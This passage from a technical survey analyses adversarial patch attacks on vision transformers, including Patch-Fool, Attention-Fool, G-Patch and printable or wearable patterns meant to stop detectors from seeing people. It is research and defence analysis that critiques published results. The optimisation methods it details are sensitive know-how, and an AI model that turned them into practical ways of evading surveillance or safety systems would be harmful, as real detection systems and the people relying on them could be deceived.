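They call this smoothed attention, and it requires no retraining. In the earlier example, one key scores 8 and the other 196 score 0. A temperature of 2 lowers the first key's score to 4 and its share of the attention from about 94% to about 22%. The damaged token still has far more influence than any other single token, but most of what the query receives now comes from the rest of the image.

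The experiments used much lower temperatures, from 1.0 to 1.3. At 1.3, the favoured key in the example keeps about 71% of the attention, and a key with a score of 12 keeps 98%. The researchers plot the results as curves without giving figures. The fooling rate falls as the temperature rises for both DeiT-small and DeiT-tiny, and they report that clean accuracy rarely suffers. LeViT also benefits, but Swin gains very little.

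They argue that smoothing works because it brings each token closer to its value on the clean image, but that can't hold in general. On an unattacked image, ordinary attention reproduces the clean token exactly, and smoothing moves it away. Raising the temperature therefore introduces a small error on every image in exchange for a smaller error on attacked ones, and a high enough temperature would reduce attention to a plain average.

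A white-box attacker who knows the temperature also has a simple way to compensate for it. At a temperature of 1.3, a score of 10.4 has the same effect as a score of 8 had before, so the attacker needs a query-key match 30% stronger. Nothing in the defence prevents that, although the limits on pixel values may make it hard to achieve. Later work kept the same diagnosis but looked for other remedies. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2023) restrict token attention in *Defending Against Universal Patch Attacks by Restricting Token Attention in Vision Transformers*, and *STRAP-ViT* (2026) again describes the attack as a hijacking of attention.

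### Which positions are weak

The rates of 61.5% and 30.6% are averages over all 196 positions in the grid, each of which Gu and colleagues attacked. They concluded that location matters little for DeiT, but that attacks on a ResNet work best near the centre. Across positions, rates ranged from 42% to 78% on DeiT-small and from 9% to 48% on ResNet50, and from 45% to 75% on DeiT-tiny and from 17% to 60% on ResNet18.

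Photographs tend to have their subject in the middle, which alone could produce this pattern. To rule this out, the researchers attacked ResNet18 on images whose subject sat in a corner, and the centre was still the weakest region. They also attacked DeiT-tiny on images with a central subject, and the rates stayed similar across the grid. They suggest that central pixels reach more of a ResNet's neurons than corner pixels do, while in a ViT every image patch interacts with every other patch.

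The contrast is real but smaller than their description implies. The 19,600 attacked images work out at 100 per position, so the rate at any one position could easily be off by 5 points. Averaging the rates in the supplement by region removes much of that noise:

| Region of the grid | DeiT-small | ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|
| Central 4 by 4 positions | 72.6 | 42.2 |
| Four corners, 3 by 3 positions each | 56.0 | 21.0 |
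| All 196 positions | 61.5 | 30.6 |

Moving the patch from the centre to a corner halves the attacker's success on ResNet50 and cuts it by less than a quarter on DeiT-small. In percentage points, however, the drops are similar, at 21 and 17. DeiT-small is also more vulnerable at the centre, but even its corners are easier to attack than ResNet50's centre.

In *Seeing Isn't Believing*, Kazoom, Cohen and colleagues (2025) found that position strongly affected how well patches worked against ViTs. They trained a generator to produce patches that force a chosen label, and they describe the attack as black-box. On ViT-B/16, a patch 32 pixels wide succeeded 2.66% of the time at random positions and 96.74% at the centre. It succeeded 98.38% of the time when placed at a peak in a Grad-CAM map from a separate ResNet-50, which shows the regions most important for a label.

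Those figures can't isolate the effect of position, because the central and random patches also differ in alignment. A 32-pixel square in the middle of a 224-pixel image starts at pixel 96, which is on a boundary of the 16-pixel grid, while a randomly placed square almost never lines up with the grid. The results are also erratic. With a 64-pixel patch, random placement beat the centre on ViT-B/16, 87.91% to 79.89%. For the smaller patch, the table lists identical random-placement results for two ViTs, which looks like a copying error. Gu and colleagues provide better evidence about location, because they optimised a patch for each position on the grid and kept it aligned.

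### Sliding a patch off the grid

Alignment matters most once the patch is finished. Gu and colleagues took patches made for one position, moved them without further optimisation, and measured the fooling rate again, in percent:

| Shift | DeiT-small | DeiT-tiny | ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 pixel along one axis | 0.27 | 2.54 | 0.06 |
| 16 pixels along one axis | 8.43 | 29.15 | 0.31 |
| 32 pixels along one axis | 4.26 | 18.19 | 0.48 |
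| 16 pixels along both axes | 4.97 | 21.23 | 0.35 |

On DeiT-small, the patch is about 30 times as effective after a shift of 16 pixels as after a shift of one pixel. The researchers call the realigned patch "highly effective", which is fair for DeiT-tiny but overstates the result for DeiT-small, where the same patches had averaged 61.5% in their original positions.

They attribute the result to attention, which a patch can still misdirect if it lines up with the grid. The patch embedding explains it more directly. Each token is $\mathbf{x}_p^i\mathbf{E} + \mathbf{e}_i$. When a patch moves by exactly 16 pixels, the same 768 numbers are multiplied by the same rows of $\mathbf{E}$, so the attacker's content reaches the first layer intact and only the position embedding changes. After a shift of one pixel, every colour value is multiplied by a different row and part of the pattern spills into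 the neighbouring token, so the arrangement of pixels is lost before attention begins.

Attacks on ViTs can also work off the grid, though less well, if the attacker optimises the patch for the position it will occupy. In another test, the researchers placed the adversarial patch at random positions, so that it usually overlapped several image patches. The fooling rate on DeiT-small fell from 61.5% to 47.9%, which was still higher than ResNet50's.

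Someone holding a printed pattern in front of a camera can't know to the pixel where it must sit. They also can't know the rest of the picture, and these patches rarely work on new images. A 16-pixel patch made for one photograph fooled DeiT-small on only 2.1% of others. A physical attack therefore needs a single pattern that works in many scenes and at any offset from the grid.

### G-Patch

Mingzhen Shao (2023), in *Random Position Adversarial Patch for Vision Transformers*, designed such a pattern, called G-Patch. Five convolutional layers, the generator, turn random noise into a square patch. A second component pastes the patch at a random position on a training photograph, and the ViT under attack classifies the result. The attacker then backpropagates through the ViT, whose weights stay fixed, and updates the generator. If $\mathbf{m}$ is the mask for a random position, $p_\phi$ the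 patch from a generator with weights $\phi$, placed at that position, and $\hat{y}$ the label the attacker wants, the goal is

$$\max_{\phi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{x},\mathbf{m}}\left[\log P\big(\hat{y} \mid (1-\mathbf{m})\odot\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{m}\odot p_\phi\big)\right].$$

Averaging over positions makes the patch less sensitive to its alignment with the grid, just as Brown and colleagues' averaging over transformations made their patch less sensitive to camera angle. The paper compares the design to a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a generator competes with a second network that learns to detect its output. Unlike in a GAN, the second network here is not trained, so the two don't compete.

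An attack succeeds when the model assigns the chosen label to an image it had classified correctly. The success rates are in percent, and the patches cover about 5%, 8% and 13% of the image.

| Patch size in pixels | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/16 | Swin-B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 by 48 | 6.7 | 2.7 | 59.5 |
| 64 by 64 | 69.6 | 64.3 | 96.8 |
| 80 by 80 | 97.1 | 88.7 | 99.6 |

A patch that works without aligning to the grid has to cover more of the image. An aligned patch covering 0.5% of the image can fool DeiT-small, though only on the photograph it was made for, and the attacker usually can't choose the resulting label. G-Patch, which doesn't need to be aligned, barely works on ViT-B/16 at 5%. Its success rises steeply at larger sizes, and geometry may explain part of that rise. Wherever it falls, a 48-pixel square covers at least four whole image patches, a 64-pixel square at least nine, and an 80-pixel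 square at least 16, so a larger square gives the attacker full control of more tokens even when it is misaligned.

Swin is the weakest of the three against G-Patch, although Gu and colleagues found Swin models about as robust as CNNs against one small patch, and Joshi and colleagues found them the most robust of all. Mingzhen Shao attributes this weakness to Swin's greater use of low-level features. Another possible explanation is the size of Swin's windows, which are 28 pixels wide in the first stage. A 64-pixel patch always fills at least one window completely, so the tokens there have no intact neighbours to outweigh the damage, whereas a 16-pixel patch would leave some intact.

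G-Patch still worked after several distortions that a printer or camera might introduce. It kept more than 80% of its success on ViT-B/16 when its brightness range was halved, and shifting its colours reduced success by less than one point. Strong random noise did more harm, with success on Swin falling from 83.4% at the mildest noise level tested to 56.2% at the harshest.

The physical test used an office laser printer, A4 paper and a phone camera, indoors and outdoors, with ViT-B/16 as the target. The photographs include bent prints and steep camera angles, and the model gives the wrong label in the published examples. These examples show that a printed patch can fool a ViT, but the paper reports no success rate for printed patches, so how often they work is unknown.

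### Patterns meant for clothing

In *Vision Transformers*, Cools, Maathuis and colleagues (2025) adapted a method that others had developed to hide people from CNN-based detectors, and applied it to ViTs. They fine-tuned four ViT-B/16 models to decide whether an image contained a person. While optimising each patch, they randomly rotated, resized, sheared and brightened it. They also bent it with simulated creases, since a patch on a shirt would have to survive folds. The objective lowered the predicted probability of a person, kept the pattern similar to a natural image, and penalised abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels.

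The resulting patches made the models miss people at very different rates:

| Model and earlier training | People missed with the patch (%) |
|---|---|
| ViT, ImageNet-21k (larger, labelled) | 40.04 |
| ViT, ImageNet-1k (smaller, labelled) | 66.40 |
| DINOv3 (self-supervised) | 65.17 |
| DINO (self-supervised) | 99.97 |

The four models share an architecture, so the 60-point spread must come from training or from how the patches were optimised. Cools and colleagues credit the ImageNet-21k model's better result to larger and more varied training data. That is plausible, but they used one random seed, and the number of optimisation steps ranged from about 3,000 to 5,300. They also present the results as evidence that adversarial patches transfer from CNNs to ViTs, but they optimised patches separately for each ViT, so the results show that the method transfers rather than the patches themselves.

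The success rates are hard to interpret as a measure of how well the patch's pattern fools the model. During testing the patch was resized to 30–60% of the image, far larger than a G-Patch, so it could have hidden the person just by covering them. Testing a random-noise patch of the same size would show how much the pattern contributes, but the researchers leave that to future work. The success rate also counts people the model would have missed without the patch. After fine-tuning, DINOv3 already missed about 31% of people in clean test images, although a second table lists its accuracy before the attack as 94.20%.

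The creases were also digital. Cools and colleagues name border control and surveillance as the settings that concern them, but they had not yet printed the patches or photographed anyone wearing one.

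## Making one patch draw attention: Patch-Fool

Joshi et al. and Gu et al. built their patches only to raise the loss on the label, and any shift of attention towards a patch was a side effect. Patch-Fool (Fu et al., 2022) makes attention part of the attacker's objective. Fu et al. borrowed the idea from attacks on language models that replace a word with a synonym. A patch plays much the same role in a ViT as a word does in a language model, so they expected that completely rewriting one patch would disturb attention more than faintly changing the whole image.

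The attacker chooses both a position $p$ in the grid and a change $\delta$ to the image patch there:

$$\max_{p,\,\delta}\; L(\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{m}_p \odot \delta,\; y).$$

The mask $\mathbf{m}_p$ is 1 inside image patch $p$ and 0 elsewhere. The attack places no limit on the size of $\delta$, so adding it can replace the patch with any pixels. Fu and colleagues first use the clean image to choose the patch's position, then optimise the pixels there.

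### Choosing the patch by attention

To choose the position, the attacker runs the clean image through the model and adds up the attention that each token receives in layer 5:

$$s_j = \sum_{h}\sum_{i} a_{ij}^{(5,h)}.$$

Here $a_{ij}^{(5,h)}$ is the attention weight that query $i$ gives to key $j$ in head $h$. DeiT-B has 12 heads with 197 queries each, and each query's weights sum to 1, so the layer's weights total 2,364, an average of 12 per token. The attacker chooses the image patch that receives the highest total attention, or the top two, three or four if the attack covers several patches.

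Fu and colleagues chose layer 5, an early layer, because tokens in later layers contain information from many image patches, so the attention a token receives there is weaker evidence about the patch it started from. When they varied the layer on DeiT-B, attention totals from layers 1 to 6 gave robust accuracies of 21.0% to 24.0%, while totals from layers 7 to 12 gave 27.5% to 28.1%. Choosing a patch at random gave 24.76%, so using attention from the late layers made the attack weaker than choosing at random.

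Patch-Fool tested the choice of patch on 2,500 random ImageNet images, using cross-entropy as the only loss. For comparison, it chose patches by saliency, the average size of the gradient over a patch's pixels. The table gives robust accuracy, in percent, with one patch rewritten.

| Model | Random patch | Most salient patch | Most attended patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-Ti | 5.21 | 6.49 | 4.01 |
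| DeiT-S | 7.41 | 11.70 | 6.25 |
| DeiT-B | 24.76 | 24.67 | 22.12 |
| ResNet-18 | 20.43 | 12.66 | – |
| ResNet-50 | 31.57 | 24.00 | – |
| ResNet-152 | 32.09 | 22.64 | – |

When the attack targets each model's weakest patch, DeiT-S keeps 6.25% accuracy and ResNet-50 keeps 24.00%. DeiT-S is almost 18 points behind, though it led by almost 19 under PGD.

Fu and colleagues conclude that DeiTs are consistently less robust than ResNets of similar size, but this is too strong for the largest pair, DeiT-B and ResNet-152. The two differ by half a point, which is less than the sampling error on 2,500 images. A clear gap appears only when the attacker rewrites two patches, which reduces accuracy to 1.32% for DeiT-B and 7.41% for ResNet-152.

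Choosing the patch well rather than at random lowers robust accuracy by only 1 to 3 points on the transformers, compared with 8 to 9 on the ResNets. This fits Gu and colleagues' finding that an attacker can succeed almost anywhere on a DeiT. On DeiT-S, choosing the patch by saliency leaves robust accuracy 4 points higher than choosing at random. Joshi and colleagues chose blocks by saliency for every model, so their one-block results may overstate some transformers' robustness.

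### Adding attention to the loss

Once the position is fixed, the attacker tries to make the patch draw attention in every layer. The attention loss for layer $l$ is the same total as before, but now for the chosen patch and on the attacked image:

$$L_{\text{attn}}^{(l)} = \sum_{h}\sum_{i} a_{ip}^{(l,h)}, \qquad L = L_{\text{CE}} + \alpha \sum_{l} L_{\text{attn}}^{(l)}.$$

$L_{\text{CE}}$ is the cross-entropy on the true label, and Fu and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.002. The attacker maximises the sum.

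The two aims can conflict. A change that draws more attention to the patch may also make its content look more like the true label. Fu and colleagues deal with this by adapting a method from *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning* (2020), which trains one network on several tasks whose gradients sometimes point in opposing directions. Let $\mathbf{g}$ be the gradient of the cross-entropy and $\mathbf{g}_l$ the gradient of the attention loss in layer $l$. If their dot product is negative, the attacker removes the part of $\mathbf{g}_l$ that points against $\mathbf{g}$:

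$$\mathbf{g}_l' = \mathbf{g}_l - \frac{\mathbf{g}\cdot\mathbf{g}_l}{\|\mathbf{g}\|^2}\,\mathbf{g}.$$

Otherwise $\mathbf{g}_l' = \mathbf{g}_l$. The attacker then moves in the direction $\mathbf{g} + \alpha\sum_l \mathbf{g}_l'$.

Suppose a patch had only two numbers to change, with a cross-entropy gradient of (1, 0) and an attention gradient of (−1, 1). Their dot product is −1, so they conflict. Adding them with equal weight gives (0, 1), a step that does not raise the cross-entropy. The squared length of the cross-entropy gradient is 1, so the projection adds (1, 0) to the attention gradient, which becomes (0, 1). Adding this to the cross-entropy gradient gives (1, 1), a step that raises the cross-entropy as fast as if the attention loss were absent.

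The original method treats its tasks equally, so it would project each gradient against the other and shrink the cross-entropy gradient in this example to (0.5, 0.5). Patch-Fool leaves that gradient unchanged, which makes attention a secondary goal.

Fu and colleagues pass the combined direction to Adam, an optimiser that scales the step for each pixel value by the recent size of its gradient. They take 250 steps, starting with a step size of 0.2 and cutting it by 5% every ten steps. The projection makes the actual step less likely to work against the cross-entropy, but the step can still have a small component that does, because Adam rescales every value separately.

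### How much the attention loss adds

Fu and colleagues compared three versions of the loss on DeiT-B, choosing the patches by attention each time. These are the robust accuracies, in percent:

| Loss | 1 patch | 2 patches | 3 patches | 4 patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy only | 22.12 | 1.32 | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| Attention loss simply added | 63.46 | 16.11 | 1.96 | 0.10 |
| Attention loss added with projection | 18.95 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.04 |

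Simply adding the attention loss to the cross-entropy ruins the attack, perhaps because the attention loss can grow much larger. If every query in DeiT-B gave all its attention to the patch, the weighted attention term would reach about 57. The cross-entropy of a model that spreads its probability evenly over the 1,000 ImageNet labels is only 6.9. An attacker who maximises the plain sum can therefore gain far more by drawing attention than by causing an error, and may end up with a patch that many queries attend to but that doesn't mislead the model.

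With the projection, the attention loss helps slightly. DeiT-B classifies 81.90% of clean images correctly. Cross-entropy alone lowers this by almost 60 points, and adding the attention loss lowers it by another 3.17, about a twentieth of the total drop. That is about one in seven of the images still classified correctly under cross-entropy alone. Some of this could be noise, because layer 5 gave 21.03% in the test of layers and 22.12% in the test of selection methods, under what look like the same conditions.

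The paper also reports results with both losses only for DeiT-B. The gap between DeiT-S and ResNet-50 was measured with cross-entropy alone, so the attention loss did not contribute to it. In later tests, the results labeled Patch-Fool for DeiT-Ti and DeiT-S exactly match the cross-entropy results.

*Understanding Robustness of Visual State Space Models for Image Classification* (Du, Li and Xu, 2024) reran Patch-Fool with the same attention-loss weight $\alpha$ and optimiser, but on randomly chosen patches. DeiT-S kept 6.6% accuracy and DeiT-B 25.4%. Fu and colleagues had measured 7.41% and 24.76% on random patches without the attention loss, so there is no clear sign that the loss helped in the rerun. However, the two studies used different samples of images.

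The optimiser probably matters more. Patch-Fool with a random position and no attention loss fools DeiT-S about 91% of the time, compared with 61.5% for Gu and colleagues' patches of the same size. It also takes 250 steps instead of 10,000.

Attention could still contribute to the damage. A patch optimised for cross-entropy alone can draw attention, as Gu and colleagues saw in their rollout maps, and an explicit attention loss would then have little to add. Fu and colleagues show that Patch-Fool changes the attention maps of DeiT-S far more than PGD does, but the two attacks differ in both the loss and the kind of change they allow. An attention map for a patch optimised for cross-entropy alone would help separate the effects of these two differences. The attention loss may also be a weak way to draw attention. Lovisotto, Finnie and colleagues (2022) argue in *Give Me Your Attention* that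 a loss on attention weights has very small gradients because it comes after the softmax.

### Changing only some of the pixels

Fu and colleagues then asked how much of a patch the attacker has to change. In Sparse Patch-Fool, a second mask $\mathbf{M}$ selects which pixels inside the chosen patches may change, and it can select at most $k$ of them:

$$\max_{p,\,\delta,\,\mathbf{M}}\; L(\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{m}_p \odot \mathbf{M} \odot \delta,\; y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\mathbf{M}\|_0 \le k.$$

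The attacker learns the mask along with the pixel changes. Every pixel has a continuous score, and only the $k$ pixels with the highest scores change. Picking the top $k$ has no useful gradient, so the attacker ignores that step when computing gradients and updates all the scores, including those of pixels currently left out.

One image patch has 256 pixels, or 0.51% of the image. The table gives robust accuracy, in percent, for DeiT-S and ResNet-50 when the attacker may change one patch, four patches or the whole image.

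| Pixels changed | DeiT-S, 1 patch | ResNet-50, 1 patch | DeiT-S, 4 patches | ResNet-50, 4 patches | DeiT-S, anywhere | ResNet-50, anywhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% (about 25) | 68.99 | 57.01 | 65.99 | 47.96 | 68.39 | 49.20 |
| 0.10% (about 50) | 59.74 | 48.96 | 52.20 | 34.05 | 51.44 | 24.16 |
| 0.30% (about 150) | 26.84 | 30.69 | 15.62 | 12.58 | 14.02 | 0.76 |
| 0.40% (about 200) | 16.63 | 26.52 | 7.57 | 9.46 | 6.77 | 0.36 |
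| 0.80% (about 400) | – | – | 0.32 | 3.69 | 0.44 | 0.04 |

When the attacker changes 50 pixels in one patch, DeiT-S is 11 points ahead. At 200 pixels, more than three quarters of the patch, it is 10 points behind. If the attacker can scatter the changes across the image, DeiT-S stays ahead throughout. Fu and colleagues attribute this to perturbation density, the number of changed pixels per patch. Low-density changes resemble the faint local changes that ViTs tolerate well, while high-density changes replace a token's content.

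Both the density of changed pixels within a patch and the number of damaged tokens matter. At about 50 changed pixels per patch, DeiT-S leads by 11 points if the attacker changes one patch but trails by 2 if the attacker changes four.

Among the larger models, the ViT also stays ahead of the ResNet until many more pixels are changed. With 200 pixels changed in one patch, DeiT-B kept 32.13% accuracy, compared with 25.12% for ResNet-152. With 250 pixels changed, nearly the whole patch, DeiT-B kept 24.24% and ResNet-152 kept 21.75%. Fu and colleagues' claim that dense changes make ViTs the weaker models holds well for DeiT-S, but results from a single dense patch aren't enough to establish it for DeiT-B.

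They also held the number of pixels at about 250 and varied how many patches the attacker could spread them over:

| Patches available | DeiT-S | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.89 | 24.00 |
| 4 | 3.61 | 6.93 |
| 16 | 1.44 | 1.24 |
| 64 | 2.64 | 0.16 |
| All 196 | 3.57 | 0.16 |

Spreading the perturbed pixels across 16 patches instead of one makes the attack on DeiT-S stronger, much as scattering them did in Joshi and colleagues' tests. Putting them all in one patch is worst for DeiT-S only relative to a ResNet, because the ResNet withstands the attack much better when the damage is concentrated in one place.

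DeiT-S appears to recover beyond 16 patches only because the search is imperfect, since an attacker allowed to use all 196 patches could still choose the best 16. The same problem affects ResNet-50 at 25 pixels, where the search lowered accuracy to 38.54% with 32 patches but only to 49.20% with the whole image available. DeiT-S leads by enough in that test that a better search might not change the ranking. Its 3-point lead at 250 scattered pixels means little, because both models have almost completely failed.

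### Changing a patch faintly

Mild Patch-Fool limits the strength of the change instead of the number of pixels changed. After every step, the attacker either clips each pixel's change to a maximum or scales the whole change down to a maximum length. The table gives robust accuracy, in percent, for the clipped version.

| Largest change, in grey levels | DeiT-S, 1 patch | ResNet-50, 1 patch | DeiT-S, 4 patches | ResNet-50, 4 patches |
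|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 66.83 | 51.16 | 28.33 | 15.02 |
| 16 | 60.62 | 43.71 | 7.25 | 5.85 |
| 32 | 45.83 | 35.18 | 0.64 | 2.44 |
| 64 | 30.77 | 29.17 | 0.00 | 1.12 |
| 128 | 14.50 | 24.64 | 0.00 | 0.41 |
| No limit | 6.25 | 24.00 | 0.00 | 1.04 |

With one patch, the ranking of the two models reverses between limits of 64 and 128 grey levels. ResNet-50's accuracy is already close to its minimum at 64 levels and falls only 5 more points when the limit is removed, while DeiT-S's falls another 25. With four patches, the ranking reverses between 16 and 32 levels. Limiting the length of the change instead gives the same pattern, and the ranking for one patch reverses between lengths of 2 and 4. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a length of 4 spread evenly over a patch's 768 colour values changes each by about 37 grey levels.

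Perhaps DeiT-S keeps getting worse because a patch needs large pixel changes before its key can dominate the softmax. Fu and colleagues didn't measure attention at each strength, so this is a guess. Their two-patch results are also unreliable. They list the same figures for DeiT-Ti and DeiT-S at 8 and 16 grey levels, which looks like a copying error.

A more serious problem is that the ViT's advantage against faint patches may come from training. Fu and colleagues used the official weights for both families, so the DeiTs and ResNets were trained with different recipes. On Gu and colleagues' matched pair, patches limited to 8 grey levels had fooling rates of 4.1% for DeiT-small and 2.9% for ResNet50. Under the same limit, Fu and colleagues' figures work out at about 16% for DeiT-S and 33% for ResNet-50. Both models did worse against this stronger attack, but the ResNet's rate rose far more,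 making it the more vulnerable of the two. Running Mild Patch-Fool on the matched pair would show whether this reversal depends on the architecture or the training recipe.

The results for wholly rewritten patches are more reliable, because Gu and colleagues found the same ranking with matched training. The training recipe still has a large effect. In the rerun by Du and colleagues, attacking one patch cut accuracy to 0.1% for ViT-S/16 and 12.2% for ViT-B/16, well below the DeiTs of the same sizes. Adversarial training, which puts attacked images in the training set, also raises robust accuracy against Patch-Fool, though less than against PGD.

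### Other positions and other kinds of attention

Fu and colleagues optimised a Patch-Fool patch for the centre of an image, then moved it to every other position in the same image's grid. Averaged over 128 images, the patch did noticeable damage at neighbouring positions but little at distant ones. Moving the patch changes only its position embedding, so this is probably because neighbouring positions have similar embeddings.

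How attention is organised also matters. Du and colleagues tested Swin and VMamba, which has no attention weights and instead passes information along scans of the image. When one patch was attacked, Swin-T kept 40.3% and VMamba-T 50.7%, compared with 6.6% for DeiT-S. Under PGD at one grey level, however, Swin-T kept only 7.3%, while DeiT-S kept 16.4%. Rankings can reverse between two transformers, just as they do between a ViT and a CNN. These models differ in more than their attention, so we can't tell from these figures how much of the gap comes from Swin's windows.

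*Corrupting Attention* (2026) points out that Patch-Fool was tested only on image classification. It adds that the attack depends on a visible patch and on attention that compares every query with every key. Deformable transformers, common in object detection, drop that comparison. Each query instead predicts a few locations to attend to, such as four, and a weight for each. The weights depend on the query alone, so an attacker can't raise them by giving one token a key that matches every query.

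Alam, Alouani and colleagues (2023), in *Attention Deficit is Ordered! Fooling Deformable Vision Transformers with Collaborative Adversarial Patches*, found that attacks designed for ordinary attention fail on these models. They attacked the predicted locations, using a loss that measures each location's distance from a target chosen by the attacker. In the collaborative version, one adversarial patch pulls the locations towards a second, which carries the pattern that causes the errors. They reconciled the loss on locations with a loss on their weights using the gradient projection method that Fu and colleagues adapted. By altering less than 1% of the image, they reduced a detector's average precision, a standard measure of how well it finds objects, to zero.

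## Attacking attention scores before the softmax: Attention-Fool

When Fu and colleagues added an attention loss to Patch-Fool, DeiT-B's robust accuracy fell by only about 3 more points. Lovisotto and colleagues argue that such a loss acts on the wrong quantity, because it rewards high attention weights, which barely respond to small changes once the softmax saturates. Their attack from the same year, Attention-Fool, instead rewards high attention scores, the inputs to the softmax. They also argue that saturation weakens ordinary attacks such as PGD, and that earlier tests therefore made ViTs look more robust than they are.

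### Two routes through an attention head

An adversarial patch can affect what a query receives by changing the value its token passes on, or by changing how much attention the query gives to each token. The product rule separates these two routes. A head's output for query $i$ is $\mathbf{o}_i = \sum_j a_{ij}\mathbf{v}_j$, so for small changes

$$d\mathbf{o}_i = \sum_j a_{ij}\, d\mathbf{v}_j + \sum_j da_{ij}\,\mathbf{v}_j.$$

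The first sum holds the attention weights fixed and the second holds the values fixed. Lovisotto and colleagues write the same rule for a whole head. With $X$ for the tokens that enter it, $A(X)$ for its attention weights, $W_V$ for its value projection and $1_X$ for a matrix of ones,

$$\nabla_X \text{SA} = \left[A(X)1_X + (\nabla_X A(X))X\right]W_V.$$

They divided the second term in the brackets by the first, entry by entry, and took the median over tokens and heads. The median ranged from 0.027 to 0.066 for one photograph across the first six layers of five ViTs and DeiTs. The gradient through the attention weights is therefore typically about 20 times smaller than the gradient through the values. PGD keeps only the sign of each pixel's total gradient, so when the two gradients have opposite signs, the larger one usually sets the step. As a result, the attacker improves what the patch's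 token passes on and mostly ignores how much attention it draws.

Saturation explains why the attention route is so weak. The derivative of an attention weight with respect to its own score is

$$\frac{\partial a_{ij}}{\partial s_{ij}} = a_{ij}(1 - a_{ij}).$$

The derivative of an attention weight with respect to its own score is 0.25 when the weight is 0.5. At a weight of 0.999 or 0.001 it is 0.000999, about 250 times smaller. Suppose a query gives 99.9% of its attention to one token and 0.1% to the attacker's patch. Raising the patch's score by 1 increases its share only to about 0.3%, but raising it by 7 gives the patch 52%, and raising it by 14 gives it 99.9%. The attacker could therefore gain almost all of the query's attention, even though the gradient at the starting point is very small. These small gradients are correct, unlike those that a computer rounds to zero.

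The factor of 20 doesn't hold throughout the model. In the paper's appendix, the researchers repeated the measurement on 100 images and all 12 layers. The ratio stayed between 0.027 and 0.080 in the first eight layers, but in the last layer it ranged from 0.10 for DeiT-B to 0.47 for ViT-S. The attention gradient is therefore far from negligible in the last layer, just before the model predicts the label from the class token. Even where the median is small, a minority of heads may have a large attention gradient, and an attacker may need only a few heads.

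The researchers suggest that patches are less effective when the ratio is smaller, since DeiTs tend to have smaller ratios than ViTs and to be harder to fool. But this pattern doesn't always hold. In layers 10 and 11, DeiT-B has larger ratios than ViT-B (0.083 and 0.192 against 0.061 and 0.099), yet it withstands the attacks much better.

### When one key can capture every query

A weak gradient matters only if a patch can capture the attention. Lovisotto and colleagues built an artificial attention head to find out when this is possible. They drew each token's $d_k$ entries from a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance 1, then multiplied the token by $-w$ to get its query and by $w$ to get its key. The attacker may change only the first token, by at most $\epsilon$ in each entry. The attack succeeds if that token's key receives at least 99% of the attention from more than 95% of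 the queries.

When $\mu$ is positive, subtracting $\epsilon$ from every entry is a strong attack. The researchers measured the smallest $\epsilon$ that succeeds, and found that it falls as the projection weights $w$, the dimension $d_k$ or the mean $\mu$ grows. A short calculation shows why. The attack changes every entry of the key by $-w\epsilon$, and the entries of the queries average $-w\mu$, so the attacked key's score rises on average by

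$$\overline{\Delta s} = \frac{d_k \cdot (-w\mu)(-w\epsilon)}{\sqrt{d_k}} = w^2 \mu\, \epsilon \sqrt{d_k}.$$

With 64 dimensions, a mean of 1 and a weight of 2, changing each entry by 0.25 adds 8 to the average score. In the earlier softmax example, an increase of 8 was enough to receive about 94% of the attention. Here the other scores vary, so the attacker needs a somewhat larger change.

The mean $\mu$ also determines how many queries' scores for the attacked key the attacker can raise at once. The gain in score varies between queries with a standard deviation of $w^2\epsilon$, so the average gain is $\mu\sqrt{d_k}$ standard deviations above zero. With a mean of 0.5 and 4 dimensions, the average is one standard deviation above zero, and the score falls for about one query in six. With 128 dimensions, it is 5.7 standard deviations above zero, and the score rises for practically every query.

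The researchers attribute the effect of the mean to clustering: a larger mean pushes queries and keys into separate groups, so a key that moves towards the queries gets closer to all of them. They confirmed the separation with a standard clustering score. But the separation may be a by-product of their design, which gives the two projections opposite signs. A key's dot product with the queries depends on the queries' direction, regardless of where the other keys lie. If both projections had the same sign, the two groups would overlap, and the attacker would get the same average gain by adding $\epsilon$ instead of subtracting it.

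Trained ViTs seem to meet all three conditions. Their heads have 64 dimensions, and layer normalisation includes a learned shift that can move tokens away from a mean of zero. For the weights, the researchers computed the largest singular value of $W_QW_K^\top$, the greatest factor by which the combined query and key projections can stretch a vector:

| Model | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 | Layer 6 |
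|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B or DeiT-B, untrained | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 1.21 |
| ViT-B, trained | 60.96 | 22.67 | 11.76 | 5.88 | 4.91 | 4.83 |
| DeiT-B, trained | 175.28 | 65.86 | 54.19 | 44.95 | 29.36 | 28.72 |

Training makes attention more sensitive in at least one direction. To exploit this, the attacker still has to find pixels that move the token in that direction, and the queries have to align with the result. Larger singular values also don't reliably indicate a weaker model. DeiT-B has the larger value in every layer of the table but was harder to attack than ViT-B.

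### How fast attention can change

There is also a theorem about the sensitivity of attention. A function $f$ is Lipschitz if some constant $K$ limits how fast its output can change, whatever the input:

$$\|f(\mathbf{x}) - f(\mathbf{x}')\| \le K\,\|\mathbf{x} - \mathbf{x}'\| \quad \text{for all } \mathbf{x}, \mathbf{x}'.$$

Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020), in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*, proved that no such constant exists for dot-product attention. Their proof is easiest to follow when each of the $N$ tokens is a single number $x_i$. The score of query $i$ and key $j$ is then $c\,x_ix_j$ for some constant $c$, and the output is the weighted average $f_i = \sum_j a_{ij}x_j$. If $x_i = 0$, all of its scores are 0 and every key gets a weight of $1/N$. At that point

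$$\frac{\partial f_i}{\partial x_i} = \frac{1}{N} + c\,\text{Var}(x_1, \dots, x_N).$$

The other tokens can be arbitrarily far apart, so the variance has no upper limit, and neither does the derivative. With $c = 1$ and three tokens at 0, 10 and −10, the variance is about 67, and moving the first token from 0 to 0.1 moves its output from 0 to about 5.8. If the other two tokens were at 100 and −100, the derivative at 0 would be about 6,667.

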